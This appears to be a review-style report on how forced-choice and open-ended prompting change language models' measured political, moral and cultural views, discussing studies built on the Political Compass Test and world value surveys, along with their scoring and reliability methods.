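# Forced-choice and open-ended elicitation of language models' values and preferences

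## What are forced-choice and open-ended elicitation?

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The versions used as assistants will answer questions about taxes or abortion as readily as questions about cooking. Since the early 2020s, researchers have systematically asked them political and moral questions to find out which values and opinions their answers express. Prompting a model for an answer that can serve as a measurement is called elicitation.

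Researchers elicit a language model's values and preferences in two broad ways. In forced-choice elicitation, the model must pick one of the answers the researcher offers, with no neutral option and no way to decline. In open-ended elicitation, the model writes in its own words, and a person or a second model sorts the text into categories. The two methods often give different results for the same model on the same issue, so anyone who reads that a model "leans left" or "values honesty over loyalty" needs to know how the researchers asked.

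### One proposition in five formats

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Its eighteenth proposition is "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no middle option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to language models in several response formats, changing how the models had to answer while keeping the propositions the same.

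A forced-choice prompt contains a request for the model's opinion, the proposition, the four options and the instruction "You have to pick one of the four options." Harsher versions added that the user would otherwise lose a job, or that a grandmother would die. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that used this test on language models, and ten of them had prompts meant to make the model pick an option every time.

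Now delete the order and leave everything else alone. This is unforced multiple choice. The model still sees four options, but nothing in the prompt insists on one of them, and a reply that sets out the case for higher taxes and then the case for lower ones becomes possible. (By the test's own rules such a reply is invalid, since the scoring has no place for it.)

A researcher can also allow that reply by adding "depends" to the list of options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) call this expanded choice in *Mind the Gap*. The models they tested compared pairs of values instead of judging propositions, and could choose one of the two values or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

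Röttger and colleagues also tested models without the answer options. They asked the models to imagine, for example, starting a personal blog and writing a post about their opinion of the proposition, or speaking about it on a podcast or at a town hall meeting. Every prompt still told the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", so that the researchers could compare the open-ended responses with the multiple-choice answers and see what effect the options had. On roughly one proposition in three, the two models tested this way mostly agreed when they saw options and mostly disagreed when they wrote freely.

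The last format also drops the demand. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations between users and models, and combined them with 212 political issues. For the running example, the prompt might be "write a blog about taxes on the rich". The model isn't asked for an opinion or given a statement to agree or disagree with, so any slant in the text comes from the model.

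| Format | Options visible | Must take a side | Where a neutral answer can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Yes | Yes | Nowhere; it counts as invalid |
| Unforced multiple choice | Yes | No | Outside the list, in the model's own words |
| Expanded choice | Yes | No | On the list, as "depends" or "equal preference" |
| Essay with a compulsory stance | No | Yes | Nowhere; it breaks the instruction |
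| Essay on the topic alone | No | No | Anywhere in the text |

Elicitation formats differ in two separate ways: whether the model sees answer options and whether it must take a side. The usual contrast between "multiple choice" and "open-ended" conflates these differences. An essay prompt that demands a stance lets the model choose its own wording but, like a forced-choice questionnaire, doesn't let it stay neutral. If a study reports that a model "takes sides in open-ended text", the model may be volunteering its views or following an instruction to take a side.

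The axes are a simplification. Neither prompt requires the model to give a view, but "What is your opinion?" invites one and "write a blog about" does not. Moving from a proposition to a topic also changes both the content and the format of the question, so a difference between the top and bottom rows of the table could have several causes.

### Ratings and comparisons

Most closed questions about values ask for either a rating or a comparison.

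A Likert item is a statement with a graded scale of agreement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which studies political bias, uses a common version with five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model can choose the middle point to avoid taking a side, so a five-point scale usually isn't a forced choice. The Political Compass Test uses a four-point scale with no middle, which is a forced choice when the model is also told it must answer.

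Ratings are prone to acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report an example from a survey of people. In one version, 59.6 per cent agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. Another version said that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Without acquiescence, the same share should have disagreed with this reversed statement, but only 43.2 per cent did. *Framing the Narrative* cites evidence of acquiescence in language models too, and adds open text partly for that reason.

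In a pairwise comparison, the model is shown two options and picks the one it prefers. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the model two descriptions of the state of the world, asks which it would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". For models that reason in writing before they answer, a second version of the prompt leaves space for the reasoning and asks for the letter at the end.

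Mahajan and colleagues used comparisons to get at two kinds of preference. A stated preference is what a model says it values when someone asks in the abstract, for instance whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. A revealed preference is what its choices in concrete situations imply, and for this they used 3,000 written dilemmas in which each course of action favoured different values. (The model does not act in either case. "Revealed" here means a choice about a described situation.)

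A model can answer the same item differently in each format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) gives an example in which a girl finds a mathematics class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because mathematics is too hard. The models were asked who is bad at math. Given three options, Google's Gemma model chose "Undetermined". Asked to rate the statement "The boy is bad at math", it strongly disagreed. Asked openly, it answered "The boy." The two other models in the example also contradicted themselves. Mistral's model picked the boy from the list but disagreed with the statement that he is bad at math. The researchers chose this item to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but it does show that they can happen with ordinary prompts.

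Psychologists use "forced choice" differently. In personality testing, it means an item that makes people choose between, or rank, equally attractive statements (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020, *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*). This format is meant to prevent faking. Job applicants can give themselves top marks for both diligence and friendliness on a rating scale, but a forced-choice item makes them put one first.

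Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) applied that design to language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They presented sixty personality statements once as seven-point ratings and once as thirty pairs, with the statements in each pair closely matched for how desirable they sound. Nine models, playing the parts of invented people, answered under an instruction to be honest and again under an instruction to make the best possible impression. The ratings changed a great deal between the two instructions, and the paired answers changed much less. But the models answered each pair on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", which has a midpoint, so an item can be forced choice in the psychologists' sense and still allow a neutral answer.

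Survey researchers use the term in another sense. Schuman and Presser (1977) contrast "forced choice items", which state the opposing alternatives, with statements that respondents agree or disagree with. In research on language models, the term normally means that the model must pick one of the offered options and can neither stay neutral nor decline. The rest of this report uses it in that sense.

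If every choice between two traits gives one point to one and none to the other, the total is fixed, so a respondent can score higher on one trait only by scoring lower on others. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show how one respondent ranks the traits, but not how strong any trait is. Pairwise rankings of a model's values have the same limit. When every comparison has a winner, values win half their comparisons on average, whichever model is answering, so a model that would endorse every value strongly can get the same ranking as one that would barely endorse any. Statistical models that treat each choice as depending on the difference between two hidden utilities recover some of the missing information. But in simulations by Schulte and colleagues, the scores remained partly ipsative even with thirty traits when every statement was worded so that agreeing with it indicated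 more of a trait.

### From answer to number

However the model answers, somebody has to turn the answer into a number, and there are three usual ways of doing it.

The simplest method is to let the model write its answer and then read off the letter or label. Models choose each word with some randomness, which researchers control through a setting called temperature, so a single reply may not be typical. Merzlyakova and colleagues asked every question ten times. Researchers then convert the label to a value. On a five-point scale, for instance, 1 to 5 can become −1 to +1, with the midpoint at zero. For pairwise comparisons, the value is often a win rate, the share of its comparisons that an option wins. Mahajan and colleagues used win rates for stated preferences and Elo ratings for revealed ones, leaving neutral answers out of both calculations. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give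 more credit for a win over a strong opponent than for a win over a weak one.

A second way is to read the probabilities of the option letters directly, without having the model write an answer. Before a model produces any text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come first. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), the researchers request the twenty most likely first tokens, keep those that match an option letter, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. A letter missing from the twenty gets an equal share of the leftover probability, capped at the probability of the least likely letter they observed. If no usable letter appears, every option gets the same probability.

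Some invented numbers show what the rescaling does. Suppose that for the tax proposition the letters A to D, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", have probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and that the remaining 0.60 sits on "As", the beginning of "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Dropping the 0.60 and rescaling gives 0.125, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125. If the options count as 1 to 4, the score is

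(1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.05) ÷ 0.40 = 2.375,

which is slightly on the "disagree" side of the 2.5 midpoint. The reply that the model was most likely to give has disappeared from the result. A study can thus force a choice in its arithmetic without a forceful word in its prompt.

The method used to extract a model's answers can affect how consistent they are. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated survey answers, using the same models and questions throughout. The models were predicting how a described person would answer, so the results do not bear directly on the models' own values. The researchers also tested whether the answers held when they reversed the order of the options or replaced their full text with letters. For the larger models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, on a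 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.74 when the researchers blocked every output except the valid options, and 0.76 when they let the model write freely and then had it classify its own text.

That last method belongs to the third family, in which a language model, called the judge, codes another model's text. Röttger and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label each essay as agreeing with the proposition, disagreeing or neither, and checked 200 of the labels against human readers. The labels matched in 99 per cent of cases for one model's essays and in all cases for the other's. The judge in *IssueBench* made finer distinctions, placing each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a neutral middle and a separate label for refusals. The best judge scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, and 0.88 once the researchers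 merged "only" with "mostly". It almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. Judges of this quality are good enough to identify which side a text takes, but less reliable on how strongly it takes that side.

Open-ended elicitation still uses a fixed list, but puts it in the judge's prompt instead of the model's, so the list can't influence what the model writes. The judge can use the same scale as a questionnaire, which makes the results of the two methods directly comparable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) put ratings and free text on the same 1 to 5 scale of endorsement and found notable differences between them.

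### Correlation, reliability and validity

To judge whether such numbers are any good, researchers rely mostly on correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1 (when one goes up, the other goes down) through 0 (no relation in a straight line) to +1. Much of the work on models uses a version for rankings, Spearman's ρ. With *n* items and a difference *d* between each item's two ranks, and no ties,

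ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1).

If two tests rank five models identically except that two neighbours swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when nothing relevant has changed. In a simulation, where the true scores are known, Schulte and colleagues can define reliability as the squared correlation between estimated and true scores. Nobody knows a language model's true values, so researchers look at consistency instead. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) examine whether twenty models stay in the same order on a test of cultural values when the topic of the question or the role given to the model changes. For eleven of the models, they also vary the language and temperature. The order largely held, though scores could shift by more than a fifth of the scale. Such a test can support a claim that one model is more traditional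 than another, but not a claim about how traditional either is. Didenko and colleagues also reviewed fourteen earlier instruments and found reliability statistics reported for only three.

Validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and it is harder to establish than reliability. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. With a factual question, such as someone's hourly pay, a researcher can at least in principle check the answer against the payroll. Kalton and Schuman point out that opinions have no such record, which leaves indirect evidence. One kind is convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring the same trait (the value or disposition being tested) should agree. Another is criterion validity, which is how well the score predicts the behaviour it is supposed to indicate.

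### The precedent in survey research

Long before language models existed, survey researchers found that a question's format can affect the answers. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked two comparable groups what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a card with five answers; 59.1 per cent picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2 per cent picked chances for advancement. The other group answered in their own words, and only 21.3 per cent gave an answer of the first kind and 1.8 per cent of the second.

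Nearly 60 per cent of the open answers fit none of the card's five categories, so the card may have been a bad one. Schuman and Presser therefore rebuilt the list from the answers people had volunteered and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58 per cent of the open answers, and differences remained. Pew Research Center found a similar gap after the 2008 US presidential election. When the economy was on a list of issues that might have decided a person's vote, 58 per cent chose it, compared with 35 per cent who mentioned it without a list.

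The second axis, room for neutrality, also has precedents. When Schuman and Presser asked people about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30 per cent gave an opinion. An explicit "no opinion" option cut that to 10 per cent or less. In other experiments, an explicit middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 percentage points. People who aren't offered such options will often produce a view on the spot, and the results don't distinguish it from a view they already held.

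Closed questions nevertheless became standard. According to Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, this was because open answers were harder and more expensive to code, not because open questions had proved to be poor measures of opinion. Judge models have made coding much easier and cheaper, which removes a good part of the practical case for questionnaires. Still, Schuman and Presser had indirect evidence that a well-built closed question is sometimes more valid than an open one. A person who doesn't mention job security in an open answer may just not have thought of it.

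Researchers often describe a language model by combining the results of a set of tests, called a battery, and these tests frequently share a format. Tests that share a format may also share errors, which researchers could mistake for a trait of the model. Kalton and Schuman warned that when measures agree as theory predicts, the agreement may be a "methods effect", an artifact of the instruments. For example, if some models tend to agree with any statement and others tend to hedge, their scores on unrelated traits could be correlated for that reason alone.

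The other question is which format better shows how a model behaves in actual use. Hardly anyone sends an assistant a four-option questionnaire about taxation, while many people ask for help with an essay. But a model that has to approve or reject an application is making a forced choice, regardless of what it would have written in an open-ended response.

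## Do models' political answers change when the options are removed?

Models' political answers change on a good share of questions when the options are removed, though studies disagree about how large a share. Much of the argument goes back to experiments that Röttger and colleagues ran in January 2024 on ten models: two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral, and Zephyr, a variant of the Mistral model. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the percentages don't describe current models. The design has lasted, and it changed the format of the Political Compass Test step by step.

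### When nobody insists on an answer

Ten of the twelve papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had forced the models to choose. Some researchers thought this revealed a model's real opinions; one group wrote that it gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Others needed answers that the test could score. David Rozado, who gave the test to 24 models, repeated a prompt up to ten times to get a usable answer and, if none came, picked an answer at random. All twelve papers tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else. If GPT-3.5 wouldn't answer unless it was forced to, most of what researchers had learned about the politics of language models came from forced answers.

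The ten models mostly didn't give valid answers when the prompt listed the four options but didn't order them to pick one. One version of GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer to only one of the 62 propositions, and the other version, Zephyr and both versions of GPT-4 gave none. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5 and 45.2 per cent of the propositions. The two Mistral models were the most compliant, but they still gave invalid answers to 24 and 29 per cent.

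Few of the invalid answers were refusals. Two of the researchers read a hundred of them and found that only 6 per cent were refusals to engage. 95 per cent included a disclaimer that the model couldn't hold an opinion, usually some version of "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", but these answers often discussed the proposition anyway. Arguments for both sides appeared in 63 per cent of the answers and arguments for one side in 22 per cent, so roughly a fifth of the answers the test discarded contained a slant.

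Stronger forcing prompts drew more valid answers from some models and fewer from others. Both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any forcing prompt, while GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6 per cent valid answers under all of them. The Llama 2 models answered when simply told to reply with the label, but stopped when the prompt added a threat that the user would lose a job. One of the Mistral models picked an option every time, regardless of the threat. Comparing models under a single forcing prompt therefore mixes differences in political answers with differences in compliance, and leaves out the models that don't answer.

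The researchers continued with the two models that had answered most reliably, GPT-3.5 and the older Mistral, and reworded the opening question in ten ways that should not affect the answers. For example, "What is your opinion on the following proposition" became "What is your view on". The test has two scales, on which negative numbers mean left and libertarian respectively. Mistral's position went from (−3.6, −5.2) when the prompt asked for its "perspective" to (−6.0, −3.5) when it asked how the model "perceives" the proposition. GPT-3.5 went from (−1.5, −1.9) with "perceive" to (−3.2, −4.4) with "state your opinion". Each of these distances is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's makers placed them in 2020. "Perceive" produced the more left-wing of Mistral's two results but the more centrist of GPT-3.5's, so a researcher could not correct for the wording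 by making the same adjustment to both models.

Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, and most propositions got the same answer under every wording. Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that phrasing moves the scores, while generation settings hardly affect them. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of texts) and found that politically rich texts did not shift the scores differently from neutral ones, which makes the scores a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects a model's politics.

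### Less agreement, or different politics?

Röttger and colleagues then removed the options and had the models write short texts, still instructing them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when given options but mostly disagreed with the same 19 when writing freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

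On questions that count towards the economic scale, 66.6 per cent of these changes for GPT-3.5 and 70.0 per cent for Mistral went from left to right. On the social scale, 84.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 69.2 per cent for Mistral went from authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers concluded that both models generally give more right-leaning and libertarian responses in open text.

That describes the scores correctly, but the model's political outlook may not have changed. The test includes both right-wing propositions, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and left-wing ones, such as "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold". A model whose economic views had moved to the right should agree more with the first and disagree more with the second. If it had only become less ready to agree, it would disagree more with both.

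The one-way pattern of changes looks much more like a drop in readiness to agree than a real move to the right. Such a move should have turned some disagreements with right-wing propositions into agreements, but none changed that way. About a third of the changes on economic propositions went from right to left, as happens when a model stops agreeing with a right-wing proposition.

But then why did the scores drift in a consistent direction at all? The likely reason is that the test isn't balanced. On a plain reading, nine of its fourteen propositions about the economy are left-wing and five are right-wing. Count agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1, reverse the sign for left-wing propositions, and take the average, so that −1 is fully left and +1 fully right. Someone who agrees with everything scores

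(5 − 9) ÷ 14 ≈ −0.29,

and someone who disagrees with everything scores +0.29. A respondent with no economic opinions whatsoever would move from left to right just by switching from "agree" to "disagree". The social propositions lean too. Ten of the twelve about wider society take the authoritarian or traditional side, such as the death penalty or a mother's first duty as homemaker, so disagreeing with them all looks libertarian. (The actual test weights its answers, and propositions from other sections may count towards the economic scale, so the 0.29 is only an illustration.)

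An older experiment fits this account. In a 2023 paper that is among the twelve in the review, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with the propositions negated. If its answers had depended only on its views, the result should have been the same. GPT-3.5 stayed on the libertarian left but came out much closer to the centre. Its tendency to agree with propositions had apparently exaggerated its leaning but not created it, though they ran the negated version only once.

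These results don't show whether the multiple-choice prompts drew out too much agreement or the essays too much disagreement. The researchers labelled 200 essays by hand, and 79 per cent disagreed with the proposition while 16 per cent agreed, which is lopsided for a test with statements on both sides. They suggest that a general tendency to disagree could explain why the open-ended answers looked slightly more consistent across prompts, with contradictions on 10 propositions for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5.

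The two sets of prompts also differed in more than the options. The multiple-choice prompts included the line about the user losing a job, which the essay prompts left out, and the essay prompts gave the model an imagined audience. The researchers also didn't vary the order of the options, so a preference for a position on the list could have looked like a preference for agreeing. The 19 and 23 reversals did occur, but they can't be attributed entirely to removing the options.

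### A study that found consistency

A few months later, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reported in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that large models are relatively consistent, including between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. They had GPT-4 write questions on controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, which came to more than 8,000 counting paraphrases and translations. For the open-ended version, they asked models to "give me arguments about the following question" in one paragraph.

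This appears to contradict the earlier result, partly because the two studies tested different models. Moore and colleagues concentrated on GPT-4o and on open models with between 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the open-ended arm of the earlier study used GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model with 7 billion. Moore and colleagues also dropped several smaller models that couldn't handle multiple choice. Larger models may well be more consistent, as they suggest, but excluding the models that did worst on multiple choice would make the sample look more consistent even if they weren't.

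How they measured consistency matters at least as much. Röttger and colleagues counted propositions on which the majority answer flipped. Moore and colleagues treated each answer as a pair of probabilities, for and against, found the pair that lies in the middle of a set of answers, and averaged the distances to it. The result is 0 if all the answers are identical and about 0.46 if the model completely reverses itself. An average of this kind can stay low while a lot of questions flip. Suppose a model reverses itself completely on 19 questions out of 62 and doesn't budge on the other 43. Its inconsistency is

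0.46 × 19 ÷ 62 ≈ 0.14.

With Mistral's 23 reversals, the score would be 0.17. When people answered several related questions on one topic, their average inconsistency was 0.29, and that of Llama 3, the paper's main model, was 0.19. These two figures concern related questions, so they can't serve as a benchmark for changes of format. But they show that a model could reverse its answers on a third of all questions and still get a score that looks respectable on this scale.

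The comparison with people also favors the models because people gave a plain yes or no, while the models' answers were probabilities, which can shift by small amounts. The researchers acknowledge that this probably overstates how inconsistent people are. They had trouble finding participants willing to write open-ended answers, so they did not measure people's consistency between formats.

They also compared how consistent each model was across related questions *within* each format, and found most chat models somewhat less consistent in open text. Yi was 27 per cent more consistent in multiple choice and a Japanese model from Stability AI 57 per cent more, while Llama 2 was 20 per cent less. These figures don't measure whether a model's answers change between formats, because a model that supported euthanasia in every multiple-choice answer and opposed it in every open-text answer would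 be perfectly consistent within both.

Consistency also depends on the topic, and the Political Compass Test asks about controversial ones. Chat models were much more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics, but GPT-4o was only about 17 per cent more consistent.

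Models' tendency to agree could also explain part of this pattern. For the uncontroversial American topics in English, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for the controversial ones. A model that always said yes would therefore look more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as national parks than on controversial ones such as gun control. Women's rights was one of the most consistent topics, and "yes" was the supportive answer to all four of its questions. Euthanasia was one of the least consistent, and "yes" meant support on some of its five questions and opposition on others. One of them asks whether legal euthanasia "could be misused". A firm supporter could easily answer yes, so some of the answers counted as inconsistent don't conflict.

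Agreeableness can't fully explain the steady answers, however. Sex education was also among the steadiest topics, and two of its four questions were worded against it, so on this topic the models must have been responding to what the questions meant.

The biggest difference in design may be the open-ended prompt. Röttger and colleagues told the model to take a side. Moore and colleagues asked only for arguments, then had Llama 3 decide which of the available answers the paragraph was biased towards. In most of their comparisons those answers were support and opposition, with no neutral label. Llama 3 therefore had to pick a side even for a paragraph with three points for nuclear power and three against, so the judge faced the forced choice instead of the model. (The section on why format changes the answer discusses how far judges can be trusted.) Together, the two studies don't establish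 that large models are consistent where small ones aren't. A fair test would give old and new models the same contested questions, worded in both directions, and count reversals as well as measuring average distances.

### Same arguments, different verdicts

*LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) put the same 62 propositions to six open models, most of them small, using far more prompts, and collected 156,240 responses. It combined ten multiple-choice and ten open-ended instructions with 21 descriptions of a person whose perspective the model should take, such as "far right" or "upper class", and also tested the models without any description. The wordings came from the earlier study, but the open-ended prompts no longer ordered the model to take a side. A judge model sorted the open answers into the test's four options or "none". When the researchers merged the strong and mild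 answers, the judge's labels matched their own in 87 per cent of cases.

As in earlier results, Llama 3 tended to agree with the propositions when it saw the options, but in open text it more often disagreed, stayed neutral or declined to answer. These open-ended prompts didn't demand a stance, so the pattern doesn't depend on requiring one.

For each proposition, Wright and colleagues measured the gap between formats as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the shares of "agree", "disagree" and "none". Suppose a model agreed 80 per cent of the time and disagreed 20 per cent in multiple choice, but in open text its answers were 40 per cent "agree", 40 per cent "disagree" and 20 per cent "none". The distance would be ½ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

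The size of this gap depended on the persona the model was given. With a far-right persona, Llama 3's multiple-choice and open-ended answers disagreed 90 per cent of the time. With left-wing personas, the gap was much smaller in all six models. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models lean left by default, so they adjust little to play a left-wing persona and are less able to maintain a right-wing one when they write in their own words. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Stable multiple-choice answers also don't guarantee consistency across formats. Personas hardly changed OLMo's multiple-choice answers, but its answers changed more between formats than those of most other models.

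The paper's main novelty is its analysis of the arguments the models gave. The researchers split the open-ended responses into sentences, grouped the sentences by similarity of meaning, and kept the groups that gave a reason for or against the proposition. They found 584 of these recurring reasons, which they call tropes, such as the claim that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. Most appeared in responses from at least two models. For the propositions on social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, far-right and mainstream descriptions (counting mainstream left and right as one), and another 79 appeared under two of the three, even though the same descriptions had pushed the multiple-choice answers far apart.

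Across models and personas, then, the reasons overlapped more than the verdicts did. This does not show that a model's arguments stay constant when the format changes, because all the tropes come from open text. The multiple-choice prompts also asked for an explanation, but the trope analysis excluded those explanations. The method also favours overlap somewhat, because a trope counts as shared if it appears for both personas, however rarely, and the filters had discarded 95 per cent of the sentences before the count. For example, "Love, regardless of gender, should be recognized" appeared 6 times for Llama 2 and 59 times for Llama 3, and both models count as having it.

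Shared tropes are still relevant to ideology because the researchers grouped supporting and opposing responses separately. If a trope appears under both left-wing and right-wing personas, both took the same side at least once. Llama 3 contradicts itself when, given a far-right persona, it chooses a conservative option and then writes a liberal paragraph, but much of what it writes in that role resembles what it writes in any other.

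### Declining and leaning

If a model may stay neutral, its score depends on how often it takes a side and which side it takes. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*. They gave 105 statements about American economic and social politics to GPT-3.5, a very small Llama model, and versions of both that they had fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative. They asked each model how strongly it agreed or disagreed and let it answer in free text. A judge then placed each answer on a four-step scale or marked it "prefer not to answer".

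The analysis uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that places respondents and questions on one scale. In its standard form, the probability that a model declines a statement is

P(decline) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, and β is the value of θ at which a model would decline this statement half the time. α describes how sharply the statement separates models that decline from models that don't. In a second stage, the researchers fitted a related statistical model only to the answers that took a side, to estimate how far left or right each language model leaned.

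GPT-3.5 declined to answer 92.55 per cent of the time and the small Llama 55.02 per cent. Their liberal and conservative fine-tuned versions declined far less often, at 0.42 and 1.66 per cent respectively for GPT-3.5 and 3.54 and 12.56 per cent for Llama. When the original models did answer, their leanings fell between those of their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier tests suggested.

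For GPT-3.5, that conclusion rests on only about 820 of 11,025 answers (105 to each of 105 statements), because the rest didn't take a side. Those 820 aren't a random sample, since they come only from the statements and occasions on which the model happened to take a side despite its reluctance. The test of neutrality is also undemanding, since the model only had to land somewhere between two versions that had been deliberately pushed to the left and right and also given matching instructions.

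The paper has no multiple-choice condition, so it can't compare formats by itself. But Röttger and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, and together the two studies cover answers with and without options, both when the model was forced to take a side and when it wasn't. The figures below are the shares of GPT-3.5's answers that took no usable side.

| | Prompt insists on a side | Prompt doesn't insist |
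|---|---|---|
| Options shown | 1.9% | 98% (61 of 62 propositions) |
| No options | 8.7% | 93% (Wachter and colleagues) |

The bottom right cell uses different statements and possibly a different model version, and some of the unusable answers in the top right cell probably did argue for one side. These are real weaknesses, but the differences between the columns are far larger than those between the rows. Whether GPT-3.5 took a side depended almost entirely on whether the prompt demanded it. When the prompt did, the options affected which side it took on 19 of the 62 propositions. Studies that drop the options and the demand at the same time can't separate these two effects.

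### Both formats on newer models

The models in all these studies are at least two generations old. *Framing the Narrative* tested newer ones. Seven are open-weight, and three are closed models from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The paper studied ideological mimicry, in which a model's answers shift towards the political position that a user's wording or background suggests. It covered ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using a five-point scale and open answers of up to 50 words. The open prompts didn't ask for the model's own opinion, and the scale had a neutral middle, so neither format forced the model to take a stance.

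For the seven open-weight models, matched scores from the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 per cent of cases. A straight-line prediction from one set of scores would therefore capture about a third of the variation in the other. The remaining 29.4 per cent of cases needn't all be reversals, because a score can be at the midpoint in one format and off it in the other, and some of the mismatch will come from the judges. Comparing this figure with the 19 or 23 reversals of 2024 therefore can't show that nothing has changed, though the formats still give noticeably different answers. The correlation is calculated over individual scores, so it doesn't show whether the two formats would rank the seven models in the same order.

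The two formats were also sensitive to different changes in wording. In one experiment, the researchers changed only a politically loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". This affected multiple-choice answers more than open-text answers for nine of the ten models. Among the open-weight models, it flipped the side that a model supported in 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 per cent of open-text pairs, though the open-text rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on the judge. In another experiment, they built a political assumption into the prompt, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. This affected open-text answers more for eight of the ten models. The researchers had predicted that open text would generally show the larger effects, but it did so only in the second experiment.

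Readiness to agree could also affect the results of this second experiment. In multiple choice, the model rated a statement from each side, and a model that agreed with both counted as following the assumption both times. That would inflate the effect for any model inclined to agree. But the effect was usually larger in open text, where there was no statement to rate, so agreement with questionnaire items can't account for most of it. A model writing freely may still go along with a premise just as readily, without selecting "agree".

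Multiple-choice answers varied less than open-ended ones when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, but they reversed more often when the researchers changed a single term. Repeating a prompt, the most common check in the older papers, would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording. Among the newer closed models, changing the term reversed GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answer in 20.9 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 0.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

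## Do their moral and cultural answers change too?

Models' moral and cultural answers also change with the format, but in no common direction. Unlike research on the Political Compass Test, research on culture can use large surveys in which people from many countries answered the same questions. Researchers can therefore check which format brings a model's answers closest to those of people in a given country. They call this closeness cultural alignment, and several of them treat it as a sign that the format measures values better, which is a shaky assumption.

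### Closer to which country?

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. It asked them ten questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, and 24 from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures on six dimensions such as individualism. Every prompt told the model to answer as an educated, married, middle-class man under fifty from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States.

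The models answered in four ways: picking from the survey's options, picking from the same options in reverse order, writing freely with the instruction to "take a clear stance", and writing freely with the invitation "Feel free to express yourself". GPT-4o then matched each free answer to one of the survey's options, and agreed with the researchers' reading in 95.7 per cent of 200 checks. One score counts exact matches with the country's answer. Another gives partial credit, so an answer three points off on a ten-point scale loses a third of the mark.

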